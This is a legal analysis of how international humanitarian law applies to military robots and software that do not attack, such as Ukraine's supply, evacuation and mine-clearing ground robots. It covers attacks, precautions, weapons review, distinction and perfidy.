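# International humanitarian law as a specification for military AI that is not a weapon

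## The law of armed conflict and the military machines that are not weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits what the parties to a war may do to one another and to the people caught up in it. It applies equally to both sides, regardless of who started the war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in Geneva, promotes this law and works for the victims of war. Its fact sheet *What is IHL* describes the rules as a balance between humanitarian concerns and the military needs of the warring parties, including armed groups.

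Diplomats and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about how IHL applies to weapons that select their own targets. They have said much less about non-weapon machines, meaning military robots and software used for tasks other than attack, such as supply, evacuation or repair. Yet in Ukraine, such tasks make up most of what ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles, remotely operated or self-driving) do at the front.

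### Where the law comes from and whom it binds

According to the ICRC's *Treaties and customary law*, the limits on warfare were mostly unwritten custom until 1864. That year a handful of European states adopted the first Geneva Convention, which dealt with wounded soldiers. Its successors, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, protect the wounded and sick on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Every state has joined them. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, added the main written rules on attacks in wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but some states, including the United States, are not.

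A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. Custom fills the gaps, and the ICRC's *Customary IHL* defines it as rules that come from "a general practice accepted as law". If every army moved its wounded at night because night is safer, that would be a common policy, but it would become custom only if states did so because they believed the law required it. The ICRC's *Customary law* draws the same distinction. An ICRC study found 161 customary rules, according to *Sources of international humanitarian law*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia. Under the Martens Clause, first adopted at The Hague in 1899, the principles of humanity and the public conscience still apply where no written rule covers the case. The law is therefore deliberately open-ended, which makes it hard to turn into a finished list of requirements.

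IHL binds the parties to a conflict, both states and organised armed groups. It also binds individuals, whom courts can punish for grave violations. The ICRC points out that states have a duty to prosecute offenders, and international criminal tribunals can also do so. No rule of IHL binds a machine. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* about military AI states that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for the use of force. "The robot must not block the ambulance" is therefore shorthand for a duty on a person or a party to the conflict to ensure that the robot does not block the ambulance, by steering it well, programming it well or not deploying it.

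A machine's novelty does not exempt the people who use it from international humanitarian law (IHL). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) observes that IHL does not mention autonomous weapons but still constrains them, because its rules are "technology neutral". The same reasoning applies to military machines that are not weapons, such as a robot that carries a stretcher.

No single authority decides what the rules mean. States interpret them, often in military manuals written for their own forces, and national and international courts interpret them in the cases they hear. The ICRC publishes commentaries that influence both but are not binding. A state's interpretation can also change. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a revision that describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack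 unless the available information indicates otherwise. Earlier versions had denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. An engineer who had taken the default for doubtful cases from the old manual would have had to reverse it, although no treaty had changed.

Four notions recur in everything that follows.

Distinction is the duty to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct operations only against the latter. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls distinction a core principle of IHL, aspects of which are spread over many treaties.

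Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It applies after distinction, so even an attack on a proper military target can be unlawful if too many bystanders would die.

Precaution is the duty to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, such as timing an attack for when the street is empty.

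Specific protection gives the wounded, medical staff, medical units and medical transports more protection than an ordinary civilian object has. A vehicle qualifies only if it meets certain conditions, including that it is used exclusively for medical work.

### The machines and their work

Supply robots are the most common kind. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies reach the front. Trucks can take ammunition, water, food, batteries and building materials to distribution points in the rear. Pickups, then motorcycles, and finally soldiers on foot must carry them onward. Each transfer shrinks the load and gives Russian reconnaissance another pattern to notice. Robots take over where the risk to crewed vehicles becomes too high. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, robots carried 30 tonnes a month in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a month a year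 later.

Evacuation robots make the same trip in reverse, carrying casualties. In The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine*, Kostiantyn Humeniuk, the chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, says drones have made it practically impossible to fetch the wounded from the battlefield in any armoured vehicle, medical or otherwise. The army has lost the "golden hour", the period in which treatment is most likely to save a badly injured person, and robots do not restore it. Bidochko reports that near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to travel about 12 kilometres each way and collect one casualty. A small attack drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. Another soldier had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent for him were destroyed, and the seventh brought him out.

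Engineering robots build, clear and obstruct. They lay mines as well as remove them, so the label "support" covers work with very different consequences for anyone who later crosses the field. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026), a report by Ukraine's state news agency, credits the National Guard's aerial drones and ground robots together with 143,000 mines and other obstacles, the delivery of almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo and the evacuation of 499 soldiers, some of them dead.

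Logistics software forecasts how much fuel or blood a unit will need, ranks requests, schedules repairs and proposes routes. The ICRC includes logistics in its definition of military AI but not among the three applications that raise particular concern, which are autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and uses in cyber operations. The line between logistics software and decision-support systems is not sharp, however, because a program that recommends a route to a commander is supporting a decision.

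The task determines whether any of these machines is a weapon, since much the same vehicle can carry a machine gun one week and water the next. Ukraine sent both kinds of machine to Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea, within five months. Bidochko writes that in July 2026 an uncrewed boat put ashore a ground robot with a machine gun, which engaged targets. Militarnyi's *Operation Santa* (2026) describes how Ukrainian troops later used drones to deliver 255 kilograms of humanitarian aid to the spit's residents.

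### How far Ukraine uses them

Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, or about one every minute and a half, according to Defence Ministry figures reported by Farrell (2026) in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) shows that the monthly total rose every month from January to October, starting at 7,511 and reaching 16,663 by June. The ten months add up to about 171,000 missions. In November 2025, the monthly total was just over 2,900, according to dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026).

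Units have an incentive to overstate these numbers because they earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend the points on equipment, though government specialists verify the entries. The numbers also exclude missions in which the robot was lost on the way out. It is unclear how many of the counted missions involved no violence. Ukrinform labels the March total of 9,072 as logistics and evacuation, while dev.ua describes that month's missions as "combat and logistical".

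Better evidence on the mix of tasks comes from the units. Bidochko says that roughly 95 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are logistics or evacuation and 2 percent are combat. The Strategist quotes a ground forces officer who put the share of supply and evacuation at 47 percent for Ukrainian ground robots in general. The brigade has its own robot battalion and may not be typical of the army, and the two figures may come from different stages of a fast-changing war. Farrell's view is closer to the higher estimate. He wrote in November 2026 that the vast majority of missions are simple logistics runs.

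Russia uses such robots too, though nobody outside its army can say how many. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026 and that the losses push Russia into using troops and armour for supply runs (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's tally is only 3,213 for the longer period since 2022, so either the two counts use different methods or at least one is wrong.

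A unit commander told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, that a robot near Kupiansk now survives three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, because of mines and small attack drones. Losses have been much lower elsewhere. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told The Strategist that two robots were lost in 60 missions. Terrain also stops ground robots, since most run on wheels or tracks and cannot climb or jump as a soldier can. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* quotes Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation, who expects trenches to become wider and smoother to let the robots through.

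### Who is steering

The control link is the limit that matters most for the law. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) described ground robots as "mostly still remotely operated". A person steers by video, so the robot needs a constant connection. Enemy jamming, bad weather or a hill can cut a radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and shrapnel or rough ground can sever it. Units therefore run several channels in parallel, including satellite links and mobile-phone networks, which raises the cost of each machine.

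There are exceptions, but they are narrow. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, November 2026) describes a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering. The robot only followed a route that people had chosen and soldiers had scanned beforehand. Because the crew did not have to drive, they could watch for mines and Russian drones.

So a human operator still makes most of the decisions that IHL cares about, such as whom to pick up or which street to use, and much of the question of what a machine may decide concerns the future. But someone must already decide in advance whether a remotely steered robot stops, turns back or continues on its last heading when it loses its link. The choice is a matter of money when the robot is carrying a crate of batteries, but if it is carrying a wounded soldier, stopping leaves the casualty in the open under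 enemy drones. Judging by The Strategist's account, this is the failure Ukrainian units fear most. Whoever programs the robot's response to a lost link has therefore made a decision about a protected person before the trip begins.

### Specifications, rules and standards

Engineers write such decisions down in a specification, a statement of what a system must, may and must not do, precise enough to build and test against. For a supply robot, one line might require it to halt within two metres of a person in its path, another might permit it to leave the road, and a third might forbid it to move while someone is unloading it. A good line is clear enough that two engineers working independently would agree on whether the robot had met it.

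Legal texts meet that test unevenly because some of their provisions are what lawyers call rules and others are what they call standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because it fixes the answer in advance. A law that tells motorists to drive no faster than is safe in the conditions is a standard, which leaves the answer to the driver's judgment and, if there is a crash, to the court's. A programmer can easily code the speed limit into a car, but a car that obeys it can still crash on sheet ice. The standard takes the ice into account but doesn't give the programmer a specific speed to code.

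IHL contains both rules, such as the ban on taking hostages, and standards, such as "feasible" in the duty of precaution and "excessive" in proportionality. A rule can be hard for a machine to apply even if it leaves nothing to weigh. Nobody may attack a soldier who is hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness), but someone has to recognise the surrender or the wound. Writing about autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) warned that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike. It added that when an object is military only because of its purpose or use, the signs of this depend on context and do not fit generalised target profiles well. An evacuation robot targets nobody, but it would face a similar recognition problem if its makers left it to work out whether a person is wounded.

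The best-known rules of IHL are a difficult basis for specifying these machines, because their drafters had in mind the person who fires, and these machines do not fire. Proportionality limits attacks, and the detailed precautions in Additional Protocol I address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A robot carrying drinking water does not attack anyone. Other cases are harder to classify. Ukrinform's *Українські військові вперше перевезли гаубицю на позицію за допомогою НРК* (2026) describes soldiers of the 3rd Assault Brigade using a ground robot to bring a howitzer to its firing position, the first time Ukrainian troops had done so. The robot only transported the gun used for the attack.

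## Attacks and military operations: which rules reach a machine that never attacks

Article 49 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". This is wider than the ordinary meaning because it includes defensive fire, such as a soldier shooting from a trench at advancing troops. It is also narrower because it excludes advances made without violence, such as a column driving into an undefended village without firing a shot. A robot that tows a howitzer to its firing position therefore helps prepare an attack but does not carry one out. The attack begins when the gun crew fires.

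The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2001 judgment of Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez that it does not matter who used force first. The Case Matrix Network, a legal information service on international crimes, includes the passage in a collection that also cites the ICRC's commentary for the view that "attack" is a technical term for a specific operation limited in time and place. The collection also cites tribunal judgments that define it more loosely, as a course of conduct involving acts of violence. A prosecutor might use the looser definition to argue that an ammunition delivery is part of the bombardment it supplies. If the bombardment was a crime, the people who knowingly supplied it may share the guilt, but delivering the ammunition is still not an act of violence.

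A machine built for other work can still be used to attack. An operator who deliberately drives a loaded cargo robot into an enemy soldier commits an act of violence against the adversary. If the same robot accidentally runs over a farmer in the dark, the harm may be just as bad, but the rules on attacks do not apply because nobody has directed violence at the adversary. Mine-laying is harder to classify because the violence comes later, after the crew has gone. The sensible reading is that laying the mine is the attack, because if the attack began only when someone stepped on the mine, it would be too late to take precautions.

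The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* warns against relying on Article 49 alone to define an attack. The concept also appears in Geneva law, the branch of IHL that protects persons and objects, where it may have to be read differently. Finding that a crew is not attacking in the Article 49 sense therefore settles only whether the Protocol's rules on attacks bind it.

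### Four groups of duties

The simplest way to sort the rest of the law is by what brings a duty into play.

| Group | Trigger | Main provisions | Effect on a crew carrying water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rules | An act of violence against the adversary | Articles 51 and 57(2) | Almost none |
| Operations rules | Any military operation | Articles 48 and 57(1) | Must take constant care to spare civilians |
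| Standing duties | A person's situation, whatever the operation | Rules on the wounded, captives and relief | May have to act for someone they meet |
| Status rules | None, since they classify people and objects | Articles 50 and 52, and the medical rules | Settle whether the enemy may attack the robot |

The Protocol gives more space to the rules on attacks than to any others. Those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and respect proportionality. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected, and warn civilians where circumstances allow. A crew carrying water is not attacking anything, so it has no target to verify and no strike to warn civilians about.

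The article numbers are only a rough guide, though. Article 51 mostly concerns attacks, but its seventh paragraph forbids the parties to use the presence or movements of civilians to shield military operations. Suppose engineers train a route planner to maximise the share of robots that arrive. The planner might learn that robots travelling close behind civilian buses are hit less often, and start recommending routes and departure times that match the buses'. An army that knowingly followed these recommendations would be using the passengers as a shield without attacking anyone. Article 58 also binds a party that is not attacking. The party must, to the maximum extent feasible, avoid placing military objectives within or near densely populated areas, and a depot full of army robots may well be a military objective.

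Standing duties arise from the condition people are in. A crew may come across a wounded enemy, or a man may surrender to the camera of a supply robot. Under Article 41, a side that cannot evacuate its captives because of unusual combat conditions must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A robot team that accepts a surrender four kilometres from its nearest soldier could easily be in that position. Article 54 also goes beyond attacks, forbidding a party to destroy, remove or render useless the food and water supplies that civilians need to survive, if the purpose is to deny them those supplies. Using robots to haul away a village's grain for that purpose would break the rule even if no violence were involved.

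Status rules determine what others may do to a robot, though they require no action from its crew. A robot that never attacks can still be a lawful target. An enemy who fires at it is carrying out an attack and must fulfil every duty in Article 57(2), including proportionality towards bystanders.

### What counts as a military operation

Most of a supply crew's duties to civilians along the road depend on the first paragraph of Article 57, which requires constant care "in the conduct of military operations". In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) argued that this paragraph must be able to create duties on its own, though lawyers have often read it as a statement of aims with no force until a later paragraph gives it content. Quéguiner's reason was that it covers more than the provisions after it. The second paragraph applies only to attacks,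 while the first applies to operations, which also include troop movements, manoeuvres, deployment and retreat.

The opening paragraph of Article 57 can be read to cover military operations other than attacks, although the article is headed "Precautions in attack". Quéguiner, who was a legal adviser at the ICRC, acknowledged this difficulty and replied that the paragraph is there to link distinction with precautions. That reply is rather thin, but the Protocol's wording gives better support. Article 44 obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during "an attack or in a military operation preparatory to an attack". The drafters would not have needed both terms if they meant the same thing. The fourth paragraph of Article 57 also refers to operations. It requires reasonable precautions in all those conducted at sea or in the air, which matters for delivery drones and uncrewed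 boats.

The Protocol does not define a military operation. Lawyers usually turn to Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987), *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, written by ICRC experts, most of whom had been in the ICRC's delegation at the conference that negotiated the text. In the passage that Quéguiner quotes, the *Commentary* describes military operations as "movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". The words "with a view to combat" narrow a definition that would otherwise cover nearly anything an army does.

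An ammunition run fits both phrases. The only doubt arises when a civilian contractor steers the robot from an office, because the contractor is not a member of the armed forces. But the words "armed forces" come from the Commentary, not from Article 57(1), and a state can hardly avoid a duty by hiring a contractor to drive.

Food is less clear, because soldiers eat whether or not they fight. A robot that takes rations to a trench under fire seems close enough to moving "with a view to combat", because the delivery is meant to keep soldiers fighting there. That reasoning does not cover rations for a barracks 500 kilometres from the front, or the aid that Ukrainian drones took to the residents of Kinburn Spit. A lawyer could argue that even the trench delivery only supports an operation, which is different from conducting one. The argument could draw on Article 59 of the Protocol, which covers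 towns that a party declares open to enemy occupation. Its conditions include no acts of hostility and, separately, no "activities in support of military operations". But those conditions are broad so that the enemy can trust the declaration, and they were not written to define the limits of military operations elsewhere.

In practice, the cargo matters little. A robot can carry tins of food and mortar bombs in the same load, and a pedestrian faces the same danger from either. Making the robot's caution around people depend on what is in the crates would add complexity without any benefit.

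Evacuation fits the Commentary's wording worst, because soldiers fetch a wounded comrade to save a life, even if some of those they save later return to the fight. A strict reading of the definition would give an evacuation robot a lighter duty towards civilians on the road than an ammunition robot has, which nobody can have intended. One solution is to treat the evacuation as part of the operation in which the soldier was wounded. That is plausible while the fighting continues, but strained when a robot moves a stable patient between hospitals a week later. The standing duties to the wounded apply in either case.

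The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) applies to the conduct of military operations, which should include planning them, at least where the plan fixes a time and a route. The text can be read to exclude planning, because Article 57(2) names "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and Article 57(1) names no planners. But a plan can determine most of the danger to civilians. A warehouse planning program moves nothing itself, but it might calculate that three depots need more batteries and that a convoy should pass through a market town at noon. Most of the danger to shoppers is then settled when a staff officer accepts the schedule, however careful the driver is. Ordering winter boots for next year is too remote from any operation to be covered.

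### Software that advises on targets

*Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) describes AI decision-support systems as tools that display, combine or analyse data, and sometimes make recommendations or predictions, to help people make decisions in war. Such a system may propose a building as a target, but it does not fire, and Stewart and Hinds, both advisers at the ICRC, stress that it does not "make" decisions. The commander who relies on it is deciding on an attack and so has all the duties in Article 57(2). The system's output becomes part of the evidence the commander uses to verify the target.

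Commanders have always worked from second-hand information. Quéguiner, writing with intelligence services in mind, holds those who supply unreliable information responsible for it, and commanders responsible if they have reliable information and still decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. An army does not have to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it, so an army that already has a good analysis program may be obliged to use it. This division of responsibility fits software less well in one respect, because the people who chose the training data may work for a company and never learn what the army did with the product.

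The law also limits how much a commander may infer from a technical signal. In Quéguiner's view, striking a target on mere suspicion that it is military violates distinction, and an attacker in doubt must look for more information. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces located enemy leaders by intercepting their satellite phones, but a phone's position does not establish who is holding it. If a program combined 50 such signals into one confident recommendation, that uncertainty would remain, but the officer reading the screen would not see it.

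People also tend to accept a machine's output, especially under time pressure. This tendency is known as automation bias. Stewart and Hinds recall that in 2003 the US Patriot air-defence system twice fired at friendly aircraft that it had misclassified as incoming missiles. An investigation found that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". Errors can also accumulate when one program's output becomes the next one's input, until nobody can trace where they began.

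The ICRC has accepted that these tools could help people make decisions that put civilians at less risk, by collecting information faster and more widely. Developers have proposed programs that alert troops to civilians nearby or recognise protective emblems. Supporters add that software speeds up the early stages of planning and so leaves more time for care before the strike. Stewart and Hinds doubt this last claim, because some information cannot be gathered any faster. An analyst can only learn a family's daily routine, for example, by observing it as it happens. After the US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the responsible commander said there had been no time to study the pattern of life around the target.

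In 2022 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a university institute for IHL and human rights, held expert workshops on AI in military decisions on the use of force. Those decisions are the right place to start, but this focus leaves open when a logistics program becomes part of one. For example, a program that ranks gun batteries for resupply affects which of them can fire, and so indirectly affects what gets hit.

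A workable test is whether the output provides information that Article 57(2) obliges the attacker to find out, such as what the target is or who is near it. The resupply ranking does not, but video from a cargo robot's camera might. If the crew uses the video only to steer, it is a driving aid. If the unit forwards the same video to its artillery, whoever plans the strike must treat it like any other intelligence and account for its blind spots and age. This can happen without any change to the robot, and its makers may not know about it.

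### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the Protocol applies long before any attack or military operation. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) describes this as a duty of conduct, which leaves states some discretion in how they carry it out. A state must make a proper inquiry but does not have to guarantee that the inquiry will catch everything. Some governments have proposed a stricter, binding international review for autonomous weapons, an idea that Yang calls "inchoate".

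Nobody doubts that a mine-laying robot needs a review, since it comes with a weapon. Whether an ordinary cargo robot does is arguable.

The case against reviewing a cargo robot under Article 36 starts from the article's heading, "New weapons". Armies do not ordinarily put lorries, boots or forklifts through such a review, and a cargo robot is a small driverless lorry. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" would also be hard to apply if the article covered everything an army buys, because soldiers can use a lorry to take prisoners to their execution. If that possibility counted, every vehicle would fail the review, and the state would learn nothing from it.

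Those who favour a review can point to the drafters' careful choice of words. Article 57 refers to means and methods "of attack", while Article 36 refers to a means or method "of warfare", which is presumably wider. Article 54 bans starvation of civilians "as a method of warfare", and a besieging army can starve a town without using a weapon, so a method of warfare need not involve one. Reviewers must also consider the rest of the Protocol and other applicable law, not just the rules on weapons. That would include the ban on misusing the red cross emblem. A designer could easily break this ban by painting the emblem on a robot that also carries ammunition.

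The starvation argument is a good one, but it covers only some supply systems, because starving a town is a way of fighting and bringing water to one's own soldiers is not. On balance, Article 36 does not require a review of a plain cargo robot or of a program that restocks the army's own depots. It probably does require one for a program that decides how much food passes through a siege line. It should also cover software that proposes targets, because that software shapes how the army attacks. A cargo robot needs a review once someone decides to mount a machine gun on it, even if it was not reviewed before.

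Few governments publish their weapons reviews, but the state practice that outsiders can see is roughly consistent with this. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. US definitions have covered devices meant to injure, damage, destroy or disable people or property, which excludes a robot that carries water. An Australian defence instruction of 2005 counted targeting devices as weapons. That could include software that picks out targets, but is unlikely to include a program that counts blankets.

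Even where a review is clearly required, its scope is unsettled. Yang asks whether it must cover only the prototype or later versions too, and only the hardware or also the software and its training data. Yang raises this question about autonomous weapons, but it is more pressing for a planning program, which has no hardware of its own to inspect. A reviewer who approved the January version of a route planner has learned little about the March version if the developers have since retrained it on different data. Yang also reports a debate over whether a weapon fails the review if its use would breach international law other than IHL. The wording of Article 36 seems to support the view that it does, because the article refers to "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state.

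### International texts on military AI

The United States presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first global summit on the subject. The Declaration covers military AI capabilities in general, so it applies to a planning program as much as to a weapon. It calls on states to take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep those capabilities within the law. Because it is not binding, it gives governments that endorse it a political reason, but no new legal duty, to review software that Article 36 may not cover. Support grew from 32 states to 54, according to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper written to support the working group on accountability that Canada leads under the Declaration. The paper concentrates on autonomous weapons and targeting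 software, so even follow-up work on this broad Declaration has tended to focus on the use of force.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to such systems throughout their life cycle and invited states to submit views, particularly on matters other than autonomous weapons. The resolution is therefore the closest thing to a UN text on the machines discussed here. The Assembly returned to the subject in 2025. Such resolutions are recommendations, and neither they nor the Declaration contain anything as specific as a rule on how a supply robot should behave near civilians.

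Negotiations on weapons have gone further, though not very far. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In November, UN talks ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). CNA (2026), in its version of the same story, reported that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, had weakened the agreement and left open whether the regulations would be legally binding. Even a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover a robot that only carries water.

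## Distinction: what a support machine is in law and whom it must recognise

The duty of distinction raises two separate questions about a military robot that carries supplies. The first is whether the enemy may attack the robot, which depends on what kind of object it is. The second is which people the robot's crew must be able to tell apart. A crew may have to protect a surrendering soldier while operating a robot that the soldier's side may lawfully attack.

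### Whether the enemy may attack the machine

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Nature is what the object inherently is, as with a tank. Use is what someone is doing with it now, and purpose is what someone intends to do with it later. Location covers places such as a hill that overlooks a river crossing.

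A robot carrying shells to a gun battery easily meets the definition of a military objective. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol classes equipment and transports used directly by armed forces as military by nature, and the guns cannot keep firing without the shells the robot delivers.

A robot carrying water to troops also passes, because soldiers cannot hold a trench for long without water. In September 2026, Ukraine announced the capture of about 250 Russian soldiers in an offensive called Operation Vivaldi. A Ukrainian staff officer said that the Russians had been encircled without adequate food or water, according to NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*. Article 54, which protects what civilians need to survive, makes an exception for supplies that sustain only the armed forces. If a robot brings water to a village where families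 live alongside the garrison, the exception does not apply, and an attack meant to leave the families without water would be unlawful.

The robot clearing mines from a village road is the hardest case to classify. If infantry will advance along the road tomorrow, the robot is clearing their way and the enemy may attack it. If the front has moved 60 kilometres away and the road leads only to the villagers' fields, an army robot is still military equipment, but the military advantage of destroying it is harder to identify. The attacker might argue that the robot could clear a path for an assault next month. That argument is strong only if the army plans to send the robot back to the front, because the advantage has to be definite. A robot of the same model used by a demining charity is a civilian object.

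A hired civilian truck is not military by nature, so whether the enemy may attack it depends on its use and purpose. It is a lawful target while it carries shells, but not once its owner has it back and is moving furniture, unless the army has already booked it for another ammunition run. The driver's position is less clear. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article by Nathan Wood in the Texas National Security Review, lists carrying supplies to combat units among the activities that can amount to taking a direct part in hostilities. Civilians lose their immunity from attack for as long as they take such a part. Replacing the truck with a robot removes the driver, but the same question then arises about a civilian contractor who steers the robot from an office.

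Attackers often cannot see what a vehicle is carrying under a tarpaulin. When there is doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, Article 52(3) presumes that it is not contributing to military action. The presumption covers the truck because trucks like it normally do civilian work. It does not cover an army robot, so a drone pilot who sees one with a covered load need not consider whether the load is blankets. Article 50(1) is broader for people, because it treats anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

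The presumption for objects helps little if military and civilian models look the same, as many small drones already do. Greenwood (2022), a civilian drone researcher, warned on an ICRC blog that soldiers in Ukraine might attack civilian pilots because civilians and combatants were flying identical consumer drones. The same could happen with ground robots if farms and aid agencies buy the same models as armies.

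The humanitarian organisation Geneva Call gives Ukraine's forces stricter advice than the Protocol does. Its *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026) advises crews to suspend an attack whenever they doubt that the target is a military objective and, where feasible, to confirm the target from two independent sources. Neither the guidelines nor the Protocol specifies how much doubt is enough, so programmers have no percentage to use.

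### Disguise and markings

Perfidy means inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection, with the intention of betraying that trust. The standard example is pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) points out that the same deception is not perfidy if it only destroys a building or a car. The older Hague Regulations of 1907 are narrower, because they cover treacherous killing and wounding but not capture. Other tricks, such as camouflage and decoys, are lawful ruses as long as they break no other rule.

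*Ukraine outfoxes Russia near Donetsk's fortress belt with Soviet BTR-60s* (Mukhina, 2026) describes Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukrainian forces rebuilt old troop carriers as explosive robots. A Russian soldier who sees one approaching may be wrong about what is inside, but knows that it is a military vehicle and a lawful target. The deception does not exploit any legal protection, so it is a lawful ruse. Russian markings on the carriers would have made it unlawful.

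A robot that never attacks could still be used for perfidy, because Article 37 covers capturing an adversary as well as killing or injuring one. If an unarmed robot bearing United Nations signs drove up to a trench and its crew used the soldiers' trust in those signs to take them prisoner, the capture would be perfidious even though nobody was hurt.

The rules on misusing signs affect supply robots more often, because they apply even if nobody is killed, injured or captured. Article 39 forbids using the flags or uniforms of neutral states at all, and using the enemy's during attacks or to shield or favour military operations. If a cargo robot carrying batteries got past Russian drone pilots because of its Russian markings, the delivery would break this rule. Crews who reuse captured robots must therefore remove the enemy's markings first. The Case Matrix Network lists failure to remove them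 from captured vehicles as evidence for the war crime of misusing enemy insignia. Article 38 separately protects the United Nations emblem, the flag of truce and the red cross. The use of the red cross on medical machines has its own conditions.

Lawyers disagree about whether attacking with equipment disguised as a civilian object is perfidy. A contributor to Just Security, an online law journal, argues that it is, since IHL protects civilian objects as well as civilians, and that it would be odd to forbid soldiers to dress as civilians for an attack but let them send in a bomb disguised as a car. Others reply that the law has long accepted ambushes, booby-traps and landmines, which often rely on a military object looking like something harmless. A supply robot built to look like a bakery van falls outside this dispute because it attacks nobody. The disguise would still be a bad design,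 and probably an unlawful one, because it would lead the enemy to fire at real bakery vans. An army that knowingly exposed civilians to that danger could hardly claim to be taking constant care to spare them.

Not every military robot has to be marked as military. Henderson and colleagues find no treaty or customary rule that requires armies to mark land vehicles, although military aircraft must show their nationality and military character. Russia and Ukraine have both regularly used civilian vehicles for logistics or evacuation. Wood says that armies must mark such vehicles, and cites Article 44(3). That article obliges combatants to distinguish themselves but does not mention vehicles, so Henderson and colleagues read the text more accurately, although Wood's reading would protect civilians better.

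The duty is stricter for people than for vehicles. Henderson and colleagues think a ground robot's military crew must wear uniform or another distinctive sign however far they are from the battlefield. They also suggest that future law should require a robot with a broadly human shape to wear one, because otherwise it would endanger civilians. A robot shaped like a mule would be exempt. The idea is less remote than it was in 2015. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions two humanoid robots that an American company sent to the front in Ukraine for reconnaissance.

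### The people a support robot meets

| Person | How the crew can tell | What the crew owes them |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | No sign of taking part in the fighting; anyone in doubt counts as a civilian | Constant care, and no use of them as a shield |
| Enemy fighter | Uniform, weapon or hostile acts | No duty to spare them while they fight, but no perfidy |
| Surrendering soldier | A clear expression of intent, with no hostile act or attempt to escape | No attack, and acceptance of the surrender where feasible |
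| Wounded soldier | Too badly hurt to defend themselves, and not fighting | No attack, and the duties of collection and care |
| Captive | In the power of the crew's side | Humane treatment, protection, food, clothing and medical care |

A support robot needs to recognise less than a weapon does in one respect. A weapon's operator may have to tell a shopper with a phone from a lookout using one to direct mortar fire, and Wood warns that observers often cannot see such participation in hostilities. A cargo robot's crew can stop it for either person, so the robot needs to detect people but does not need to classify them.

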